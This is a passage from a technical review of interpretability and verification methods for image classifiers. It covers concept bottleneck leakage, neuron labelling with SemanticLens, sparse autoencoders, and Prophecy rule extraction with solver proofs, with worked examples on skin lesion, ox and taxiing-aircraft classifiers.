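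Missing concepts make this worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third quantity in its scores for the other two.

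### Measuring leakage

The usual accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the λ = 0.1 model was as accurate as a classifier trained directly on true concepts, but the λ = 0.01 model was 67 percentage points less accurate than that classifier.

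They propose two scores based on mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. It measures how much more the predicted concept reveals about the class than the true one does. In the digit experiment the true concepts reveal nothing, so everything the scores reveal about odd and even is leakage. An accuracy of 69% on two equally common classes means that the two scores together carry at least 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to determine the class.

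The second score, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It would be high if, say, the score for "ragged border" also indicated uneven colour more strongly than real borders do.

Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was weakest on HAM10K, which contains real skin lesion images, so the score is best treated as a screening tool for medical classifiers. A score of zero is ambiguous because a first stage that predicts a concept badly loses legitimate information about the class, and this loss can cancel out the leaked information in the subtraction. Both scores need true concept labels.

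### Whether to remove it

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. In the ruler example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the ruler no longer affects the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell, as it should, to about 50% with rounded ones.

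However, rounding discards the model's uncertainty about a concept, and that uncertainty can be useful. It also doesn't help if a ruler pushes the border score from 0.4 to 0.7, because the rounded concept is then wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about the image.

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several design choices. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values interfered with learning the class. They advise developers to first train several classifiers on the true concept labels. If none is accurate enough, the concepts are incomplete, and the task is unsuited to this kind of model unless further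 labels are available.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so this advice would rule out most uses. He proposes letting the extra information through but keeping it separate from the concepts. His main example is a bird classifier with only 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabeled outputs. During training, he added a penalty for misclassifying a bird after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values, which pushes the second stage to use the concepts.

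This classifier was right 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independently trained model limited to the same 22 concepts. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting this classifier's concept predictions still improved its answers. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five outputs with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the limited model.

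Those results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. But the 26 extra points of accuracy come largely from unnamed outputs, and one of those could encode a spurious property. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this worry as legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. It is the main problem for a developer trying to rule out reliance on rulers. The limited model's low accuracy at least shows that concepts are missing.

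### Concepts named by other models

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive. Many recent systems therefore use a language model to suggest concepts for each class and a vision-language model, which can match text to images, to identify which concepts each image shows.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with human ones. Accuracy depended heavily on the images and the labelling model. On bird images, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. For CLIP, which many of these systems use, the figures were 53% and 58%. On computer-generated shapes, no labelling model was correct for more than 32% of the concepts it marked as present. These were fairly small models, and newer ones may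 well do better.

Poor labels sometimes still led to good classifications. On the shapes, a bottleneck trained with CLIP's help scored 0.96 out of 1 for the class and 0.31 for the concepts, while a model trained on human labels scored 0.99 for both. An engineer looking only at the class score would have seen little difference between the two models.

In some systems, the concept names have no effect on accuracy. If both stages are linear (they only compute weighted sums), they collapse into a single weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, which the concepts barely restrict. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by replacing the concepts with terms from Roman law and with random strings of letters. Accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object stayed above 85%. With a non-linear step added to the first stage, using random strings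 lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the step only reduces the problem.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines why a learned concept can fail to match its name. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but consistent ones do not. If the labelling model marks "clouds" whenever it marks "sky", the network learns a single concept under two names. Concepts learned from a separate, already labelled image collection can fail on the new images because the same property looks different there. To estimate that risk, a developer can train a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it does so, the less reason the developer has to trust that the concepts carry over.

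Tapli and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a concept bottleneck also train it with irrelevant concepts. This sanity check takes little effort and needs no human labels. If accuracy barely changes, the names in the explanation give no information about how the model reached its decision.

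## Finding the properties inside a trained network

A concept bottleneck model needs its list of concepts before training starts. Developers trained most classifiers now in use without such a list and rarely want to retrain them. They can instead search the trained network for properties it learned on its own.

The easiest place to look is the last step. A typical image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the activations of the neurons in its last hidden layer, and computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of them:

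s_c = Σₖ w_ck hₖ + b_c

Here hₖ is the activation of neuron k, w_ck is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these neurons, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has about two million of these weights, too many for anyone to read.

### Fewer weights to read

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the neurons as they were and refitted only the weights, with a penalty for using many of them. In its simplest form their method, the elastic net, chooses weights βₖ that minimise

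(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σₖ βₖhₖ(xᵢ))² + λ Σₖ [α|βₖ| + ½(1 − α)βₖ²]

The first part is the prediction error over N examples. In the second part, the term with |βₖ| pushes weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The researchers fitted layers with different values of λ and studied the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, about 20 neurons per class were enough for good accuracy. The sparse layer was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the original. Its few remaining weights also account for the classifier's behavior much better than the largest weights of an ordinary layer. With only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy fell to 58.5% for the original layer and 69.8% for the sparse one. With those ten removed, the original still reached 55.2%, so a developer who read only its top ten would have missed much of what it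 relied on.

The sparse layer also helped people predict the model's output. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five of the neurons used for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for it. Workers chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing.

Other workers described the pattern shared by the photographs that activated a neuron and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They reported a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited a fence or water into other pictures, the sparse model's output changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", respectively.

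The edits changed the original model's output only in some cases. A refitted network is a different classifier, so a developer has to repeat any such test on the one in use. Sometimes the finding does carry over to the original. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of toxic comments whose developers had retrained it to stop treating the names of religious and other groups as signs of abuse. They found from the sparse layer that the classifier now treated those names as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the output to "non-toxic" 74% of the time with the sparse layer and 62% of the time with the original.

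### Naming every neuron

Inspecting twenty neurons for each of a thousand classes by hand is still a lot of work. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to do the inspection instead. Their method, SemanticLens, leaves the classifier unchanged and works in any layer.

For each neuron k, the method first collects the images that activate the neuron most, 30 of them in the main ImageNet experiments. It then crops each image to the part relevant to the neuron's activation, using concept relevance propagation, which extends the heatmap method from the horse study to single neurons. The crop leaves out surroundings with heatmap values below 1% of the peak.

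The vision-language model, F, then converts each crop into a vector. Training has arranged these vectors so that pictures and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. SemanticLens averages them over the set of crops Eₖ:

ϑₖ = (1/|Eₖ|) Σ F(x), over the crops x in Eₖ

If thirty crops show palm trees against thirty different skies, averaging weakens the skies and keeps the palms.

To label the neuron, the developer writes a list of candidate concepts, and the same model converts each into a vector. The measure of fit is the cosine similarity

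s(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Phrases such as "an image of" affect the vector too, so SemanticLens subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty prompt, ϑ₀, that contains no concept. The neuron gets the label with the highest remaining score, or no label if every score is too low.

A developer can also use the same arithmetic to search for neurons, for example by typing "watermark" to find those that respond to text printed over pictures. In the horse study, by contrast, researchers noticed the copyright tag only after heatmaps highlighted it.

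A network can contain a watermark neuron but hardly use it for a given class. SemanticLens therefore also measures relevance by dividing the class output for each image among the neurons that produced it. The audits use each neuron's highest relevance for the class across the test images.

### Valid, spurious and unexpected

For an audit, the developer writes two lists, one of properties the class should depend on and one of properties it should not. Each neuron gets a score for its best match on each list:

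aₖ(valid) = max over v in the valid list of [s(ϑᵥ, ϑₖ) − s(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

aₖ(spurious) = max over v in the spurious list of [s(ϑᵥ, ϑₖ) − s(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

Suppose a neuron used for the class "ox" has a similarity of 0.26 to "palm tree", 0.21 to the empty prompt, and 0.19 to "curved horns", its best match on the valid list. Subtracting the empty-prompt similarity gives a spurious score of 0.05 and a valid score of −0.02, so the audit marks the neuron as spurious. In a sound classifier, every neuron with high relevance would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score.

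If the similarity to "palm tree" were only 0.20, both scores would be negative. The neuron would still matter to the decision, but neither list would describe it. Dreyer and colleagues call such neurons unexpected, and a person has to look at their images. The audit can therefore reveal properties that nobody thought of in advance, unlike a test for a specific property such as rulers.

For the ox class, for example, the researchers labelled neurons in a thoroughly trained ResNet-50 with terms such as "horns", "ploughing" and "pastures". Three neurons relevant to the class matched none of the terms. The images for these neurons showed palm trees, watermarks, and people whom the researchers describe as Indian. All three occur in ImageNet's ox photographs, many of which show farmers working with the animals.

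Dreyer and colleagues give neuron 179 as the source of "Indian person", but elsewhere they describe it as responding to long-furred animals on green grass. This may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both.

### What the ox class depends on

The researchers added the new terms to the spurious list and audited the class again, counting only neurons whose relevance reached 2.8% on at least one test image. Some of these neurons matched valid properties, including curved horns and short, rough fur. Others matched "Indian person", "palm tree" and "cart".

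These scores show what the neurons resemble and how much they contribute. The researchers also ran a property check. They used an image generator to make pictures that contained the spurious properties but no ox, and compared the classifier's "ox" output on these pictures with its output on real ox photographs. They measured the separation between the two sets of outputs with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph gets a higher output than a randomly chosen generated picture. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

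With a person, a palm tree or a cart alone, the AUC was above 0.98. With all three together it fell to 0.91, so the picture without an ox scored higher in about one comparison in eleven. "Ox" was also among the classifier's top five of 1,000 classes for more than half of the combined pictures. A developer testing the three properties separately would probably have dismissed each of them.

The generator could account for part of the drop. It learned from photographs in which oxen, carts and palms appear together, so it might add something ox-like to the scene unprompted, much as the generator in the chest X-ray study enlarged hearts. A comparison with VGG-16, an older network, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The audit had found a palm tree neuron in the ResNet but none in VGG-16, and when palms replaced savanna in the generated pictures, the ResNet's "ox" output changed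 much more than VGG-16's. Both networks received the same pictures, so a fault in the pictures alone would not easily produce that difference.

Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 more ImageNet classes and found that the network relied on at least one invalid concept for every class. It used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers and dark-skinned people to recognise steel drums. These examples are more striking than the count of 26 out of 26, because each class had a list of only about fifteen valid phrases. No such list covers everything a shovel can legitimately look like, so almost any network would use some concept that isn't on it. The evidence for these classes is also limited to labels and relevance scores, without the generated pictures that supported the ox result.

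### How good the labels are

An audit of this kind is reliable only if its labels are accurate. To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures of every candidate label and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For each neuron, they rescaled the responses so that the label whose pictures activated it most scored 1 and the label whose pictures activated it least scored 0. A method that always picked the best label on the list would average 1. The table compares SemanticLens with two earlier labelling methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, on 200 neurons in the last feature layer of the ResNet from the ox audit.

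| Candidate labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 531 labels for objects and their parts (PACO) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1,344 labels including parts, colours and textures (Broden) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

All three methods do far better than chance, and SemanticLens is about as good as the other two. But the scores are high only for whole objects. "Curved horns" and "wide muzzle" are more like the labels in the lower two rows. In those rows, pictures of the chosen label activated the neuron, on average, about half as strongly on this scale as pictures of the best label. In the earliest layers, no method was much better than random, perhaps because none of the labels suited those neurons.

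The labels also inherit the errors of the vision-language model. Averaged over five classifiers and three label sets, the score ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 depending on which of three CLIP models was used. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little training in the domain, or with spurious correlations, will make the audit misleading. For a melanoma classifier, they switched to a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. PubMedCLIP, the medical network that represented X-rays as similar when both had text printed on them, would be poorly suited to auditing a chest X-ray classifier. It could place a neuron that detects fluid in the lungs near "printed text" just because the neuron's top images came from one hospital.

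Counting a spurious neuron as valid would do more harm than the reverse. If the vision-language model itself associates carts with oxen, it may place a cart neuron close to "large muscular body", and the audit will count that neuron as valid. Nobody is likely to check it again, since the method directs people to the spurious and unexpected groups.

### Deciding which properties are valid

SemanticLens sorts neurons using the two lists, which someone has to write. In the ox audit, the researchers wrote them and put "mud", "grassland" and "wooden" on the spurious list. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers decide which properties were core and which were spurious. The paper def
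ines a core property as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious property as one that tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it.

They took 232 ImageNet classes and the five most important neurons for each. For each neuron, five workers saw the pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps marking the relevant region, and voted on whether that region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They added the heatmaps because Wong and colleagues' workers had to find the common pattern without any marking and could have picked the wrong one. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron.

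Singla and Feizi then added noise to the marked regions and measured how much the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on any spurious region lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core region lowered it by less than 5%.

A vote among crowd workers works for objects that everyone knows. Crowd workers can tell that a fence is not part of a ballplayer, but not that a blue-white veil over a mole is a recognised sign of melanoma. Singla and Feizi also warn that heatmaps may not reveal properties that have no specific location in the picture, such as a person's sex or race.

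The definition is open to dispute. Water is not part of a snorkel, but a person who saw a blurred tube in the sea would use the water as evidence that it was probably a snorkel. Whether a classifier may do the same depends on its use. It hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but a warehouse system that must recognise snorkels on a shelf should not need water. A developer therefore has to write the two lists for a stated use and rewrite them if that use changes.

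### Neurons with several meanings

Unlike the neurons discussed so far, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. A common explanation is superposition, where a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property.

An invented skin classifier has two neurons and three properties. A ruler produces the activations (1, 0), a ragged border (0, 1), and hair (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both rulers and hair, but its strongest activations all come from rulers, so an audit based on its top 30 images will label it "ruler" and miss the hair. If hair activated it as strongly as rulers did, the crops would show both, and their average vector would point between the two. The neuron could then match neither label and be placed in the unexpected group.

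Dreyer and colleagues measure mixing by splitting a neuron's crops into two clusters and computing one minus the cosine similarity of the cluster averages. In user studies with more than 200 people, this measure and their other interpretability measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgement. The mixing measure uses only the images that activate the neuron most, so it detects the second case, where the crops show both things, but not the first.

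The problem is more common in some networks than in others. VGG-16 had many mixed neurons, and ResNet-18, a narrow network, had more mixing than wider networks. Vision transformers, a more recent design, also tended to be harder to interpret than ResNets. Training settings such as dropout also have some effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations h of a layer, converts them into a longer list of numbers z, of which only a few may differ from zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

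z = σ(W(h − b)), ĥ = Vz + b

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and training finds the numbers in W, V and b. In the original version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries of z. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries. No one has to name or label any property beforehand.

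For the two-neuron classifier, the autoencoder could have three outputs, or features, one per property. It could reconstruct the activations (0.7, 0.7) from "ruler" and "border" at 0.7 each, but training favours using the "hair" feature alone because that gives a lower loss. This is correct for a picture of hair. However, a picture with a partly visible ruler and a slightly ragged border produces the same activations, so the autoencoder would report hair there too. The features that give the lowest loss therefore need not match the properties in the picture.

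A developer can label these features with SemanticLens in the same way as neurons. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features of a vision transformer as testable hypotheses. Sharma (2026) applied this approach to a classifier of aircraft types in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma blurred the matching image patches, suppressed selected features inside the network, and measured how the class scores changed. The features were relevant to the classes, but some had mixed meanings and others marked their location only roughly.

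*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson et al., 2025) reports more favourable results. Across several kinds of vision model, the autoencoders' features were meaningful and improved performance on data unlike the training data.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several designs of autoencoder on the same activations from the vision model DINOv2. One design, SpaDE, had features that perfectly matched four of ten classes, including "tench" and "gas pump", while the other designs had less clean features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made features more consistent in a ResNet-18 by changing the weights in the training loss. Both studies count a feature as clean if it responds to one class, but that doesn't show which property the feature detects. A feature that responds to every tench photograph might be detecting the fish or the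 hands of the angler holding it. Similarly, if every melanoma photograph in a dataset contained a ruler and no other photograph did, a perfect ruler detector would count as a clean "melanoma" feature.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2 and matched up to three features to each property that people had marked in photographs. Then they used an image editor to change one property at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should.

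The trained autoencoders passed to some degree, while untrained ones scored close to zero. With the TopK design on bird photographs, autoencoders with more features matched the marked properties better but responded less correctly to the edits, so some of the added matches were probably coincidences in the data. All designs matched the properties much less well than a simple classifier trained directly on the human labels. A developer who already suspects rulers and has pictures with rulers marked is therefore better off training such a classifier, while an autoencoder is more useful for properties that nobody has thought of.

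Two known faults make its features harder to audit. In *feature splitting*, one property is split across several features, such as one for a ruler's edge and another for its tick marks, and a developer who finds the first may stop looking. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specialised one covers. For example, a "ruler" feature might fail to activate for rulers with blue ink on them.

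No single score is enough to judge whether the features are understandable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches that activated it to different degrees. A language model then used the description to predict, from captions of patches from other images, how strongly each patch would activate the feature. More accurate predictions indicate a better description, and a user study supported this measure. The standard measures of autoencoder quality did not correlate with it or with one another. Klotz and colleagues found that one of them, the monosemanticity score, hardly distinguished a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

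Even well-named features describe only the reconstruction ĥ, while the classifier uses h. The features don't describe the difference between the two, which may include information about the presence of a ruler. A developer can feed ĥ to the rest of the network in place of h and compare the outputs, especially for the groups in which the classifier does worst. If the outputs change for those groups, the features leave out something the classifier uses.

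## Turning a network's behaviour into rules that can be tested or proved

A developer can use labelled neurons and features to learn what a network may have detected, but not what it will then output. A rule of the form "whenever certain neurons have certain values, the output has a certain property" connects the two. A developer can test such a rule on new images, and a computer can sometimes prove it.

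### From activations to a rule

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a way to find these rules automatically, which later became a tool called Prophecy. Each rule has the form

σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here x is the input, F_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, and F(x) is the output. The precondition σ requires some neurons to be on (above zero) and others to be off, and does not constrain the rest. P is a property of the output, such as "the class is malignant".

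The developer chooses P and the layer, and Prophecy looks for σ. It runs a set of images through the network, records the activations, and labels each image by whether the network's output for it has P. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single neurons that sorts the images into groups. If all the images in a group have the same label, the answers leading to that group become a rule. The number of images in the group is the rule's *support*.

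Suppose a skin classifier has two neurons, N₁ and N₂, in its last hidden layer and outputs "malignant" when s = N₁ − N₂ − 0.2 is positive. The developer runs eight photographs through it.

| Photograph | N₁ | N₂ | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | malignant |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | malignant |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 | malignant |
| D | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | malignant |
| E | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 | benign |
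| F | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | benign |
| G | 0 | 0.7 | −0.9 | benign |
| H | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | benign |

The tree first splits the photographs by whether N₁ is on. N₁ is off for G and H, which are both benign, so one rule is "N₁ off ⇒ benign". The tree then splits the other six photographs by whether N₂ is on. N₂ is off for A, B and C, which gives the rule "N₁ on and N₂ off ⇒ malignant". D, E and F have mixed outputs and give no rule.

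The malignant rule has a precision of 100%, because all three photographs that meet its precondition have the output "malignant". It covers three of the four malignant outputs, so its recall is 75%. The precision means little at this stage, because Prophecy keeps only groups without exceptions.

### Testing a rule or proving it

To test the malignant rule, the developer needs photographs that were not used to build the tree. If 40 new photographs meet the precondition and the classifier outputs "malignant" for all of them, the rule probably fails rarely on similar photographs, although a failure rate of up to about 7% is still consistent with this result. The failure rate could be different for photographs from another clinic.

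To prove the rule, the developer uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Here the conditions for a counterexample are N₁ > 0, N₂ = 0 and s ≤ 0. The solver finds N₁ = 0.1, for which s is −0.1, so the rule does not hold for all activations despite its perfect record. Changing "N₁ on" to "N₁ > 0.2" fixes the rule, because s is then always positive. The benign rule already holds for every possible input, because s can't rise above −0.2 when N₁ is zero.

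The counterexample is a pair of activations, and there may be no photograph that produces it. To check whether an input exists, the solver would also have to analyse all the earlier layers, and any image it found might be meaningless noise.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current tool, which can learn thresholds such as 0.2 and uses a solver called Marabou. To make proofs feasible, the tool restricts them to inputs for which each pixel and each neuron in the layer stays between its lowest and highest values across the training images that support the rule. Marabou then checks whether any input within these limits gets a higher score for another class.

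On MNIST digits, one rule for "5" had a support of 4,332 images. Its precision on test images was 100% and its recall 78%, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. These results are less impressive because the rule uses a layer of ten neurons, which are probably the scores of the ten digits. If so, the rule comes close to stating that the output is 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are low. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that rules from layers too near the output are uninteresting.

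A rule for "2" from the previous layer, with 95% precision and 18% recall on test images, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the remaining three. When a proof fails, the tool tries again with a smaller region, and eventually with a single training image, where the rule is bound to hold. A developer therefore has to check how large a region a successful proof covers.

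Testing on new images can expose a rule that fits the training data by chance. Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules to predict when CLIP would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They had 497 images and 263,168 activations for each, so a decision tree could easily find a few activations that happened to fit. The best rule for correct classification had 100% precision on the training images and 67% on the test images. Judging from the recall figures, CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule was no more precise than picking images at random.

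### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to an industrial network that helps guide aircraft on the ground. The network uses one camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. Its outputs are numbers rather than classes, so they turned them into yes-or-no properties, such as whether the distance estimate was within one metre of the true value.

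From 13,885 images, Prophecy extracted 396 rules for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones, each supported by at least 10 images. One rule, supported by 1,792 images, is that the distance estimate is within a metre of the truth whenever five particular neurons are off. A heatmap for those neurons highlighted the area between the plane's nose and the centre line, as the experts had expected. For a rule about incorrect estimates, the heatmap of one scene suggested that a blue line on the ground was interfering with the estimate. This could be checked by erasing the line from the images.

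Marabou could not handle this network's design, so the researchers tested the rules on 2,777 held-out images. The rules for correct estimates were very precise, and those for incorrect estimates had precision above 70%.

For proofs, they switched to TinyNet, a much smaller network that reduces each picture to 128 brightness values. They tried to prove that its distance estimate never exceeds 10 metres, a limit based on the runway's dimensions. They could not prove that an estimate was correct, because the solver would have needed a formula for the plane's true position in every possible picture, and nobody can write one. They took 111 sequences of at least five consecutive pictures that satisfied the same rule, and obtained proofs for 33. Sequences chosen without a rule yielded no proofs, so the rules helped find regions where the network behaves consistently.

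However, the 10-metre limit applies to the network's estimate, not to the plane's actual position. A network that output zero for every picture would satisfy the limit even if the plane rolled onto the grass. The held-out test is weaker evidence than a proof, but it checks whether the estimates are right.

### When a rule has a property's name

None of these rules refer to a property of the image. To get rules that do, a developer can have people mark a property in the images and use Prophecy to find neurons that predict it. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for a taxiing network from Boeing, based on 450 marked images, in which all the rules had 100% precision in training.

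| Property | Precision on test images | Recall on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 93.0% | 100% |
| Shadow present | 100% | 69.2% |
| Plane heading towards the line | 73.9% | 16.5% |
| Plane on the line | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |

The rule for "no skid marks" was based on only five training images. Formica and colleagues had far more data in their own experiments on MNIST digits and microscope images of lymphoma, where nearly every rule had a precision of about 99%.

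A precise rule may not capture the property it is named after. On MNIST, Formica and colleagues defined "circle" as the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, and found a rule with a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 71%. They also tried all 375 possible sets of two to four digits. The rule for 1 and 2, which share no obvious property, had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 95%. The neurons evidently carry enough information to identify each digit, so a decision tree can find a rule for almost any set. A precise rule for "circle" is therefore no evidence that the network detects loops. Formica and colleagues ran the comparison to see how recall varied, but a developer can also use it as a sanity check, by giving Prophecy an arbitrary set of classes and seeing whether the rule is just as good.

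In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues had already worked out how an imperfect match affects a proof. They tried to prove that a driving network developed by Audi never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. No formula over pixels defines a bend, so they trained a small additional network to detect bends from the activations in a late layer. A solver then searched for activations where this network detected a right bend and the driving network suggested steering far left.

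It found none within the range of activations recorded in training, so the proof holds as long as a monitor raises a warning whenever activations leave that range. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend.

The proof also leaves out bends that the detector misses. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that a road bends right and the detector fails to report it, and give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. Suppose one image in five shows a right bend and the detector misses 5% of those. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but most of that figure comes from images without a right bend, and the proof still leaves out one in twenty right bends. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the detector was barely better than chance, probably because the network had discarded that information in earlier layers.

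### Writing requirements in concepts

Training a separate detector for every property takes labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP instead, much as SemanticLens uses a vision-language model to label neurons. They designed a language called Con_spec, in which a developer can write requirements such as

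predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This means that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than "ears" in its representation of the image. To measure a concept's strength, they average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention it and compute the cosine similarity with the image's vector. The classifier they studied, a ResNet-18, represents images differently from CLIP, so they fitted a linear map, z = Mw + d, that converts its activations w into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

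The classifier had learned ten classes from RIVAL10, a collection of 26,000 photographs in which people had marked 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons like "wheels > ears" for trucks, and 522 for the ten classes together.

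To check a requirement, a solver searches a region bounded by limits taken from real images for activations w that violate it, meaning that "truck" has the highest score but z is at least as close to "ears" as to "wheels". Because the map and the classifier's last layer are both linear, the search takes only seconds. If no such activations exist, the solver has proved the requirement for that region. Mangal and colleagues found that requirements held only in small regions, some of which contained just one image. They attribute many of the violations to activations that no real image would produce.

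Even a successful proof might not show that the classifier uses wheels. Suppose the classifier recognised trucks entirely from the road surface. Because the map is trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors, it would still send the classifier's truck activations close to CLIP's average vector for trucks. That vector is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears", so the requirement would hold even though the classifier ignored wheels. A developer would need a property check on photographs with the wheels removed to rule this out.

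### Semantic heatmaps

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier, concepts and kind of map to look for the causes of errors. Their *semantic heatmap* is a grid with the 18 concepts along each side. Each cell gives the share of images in a group for which the row's concept is stronger than the column's. A developer can compare the grid for misclassified trucks with the grid for correctly classified ones to see which cells differ.

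The classifier got 163 test images wrong, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. For these 145, Hu and colleagues tried to trace each error to either the last layer or the layers before it, called the encoder. They converted the classifier's activations with the map and applied CLIP's own classification step. If this gave the right class, they reasoned that the activations must have been good enough and attributed the error to the last layer. They attributed 84 errors to the last layer and the other 61 to the encoder.

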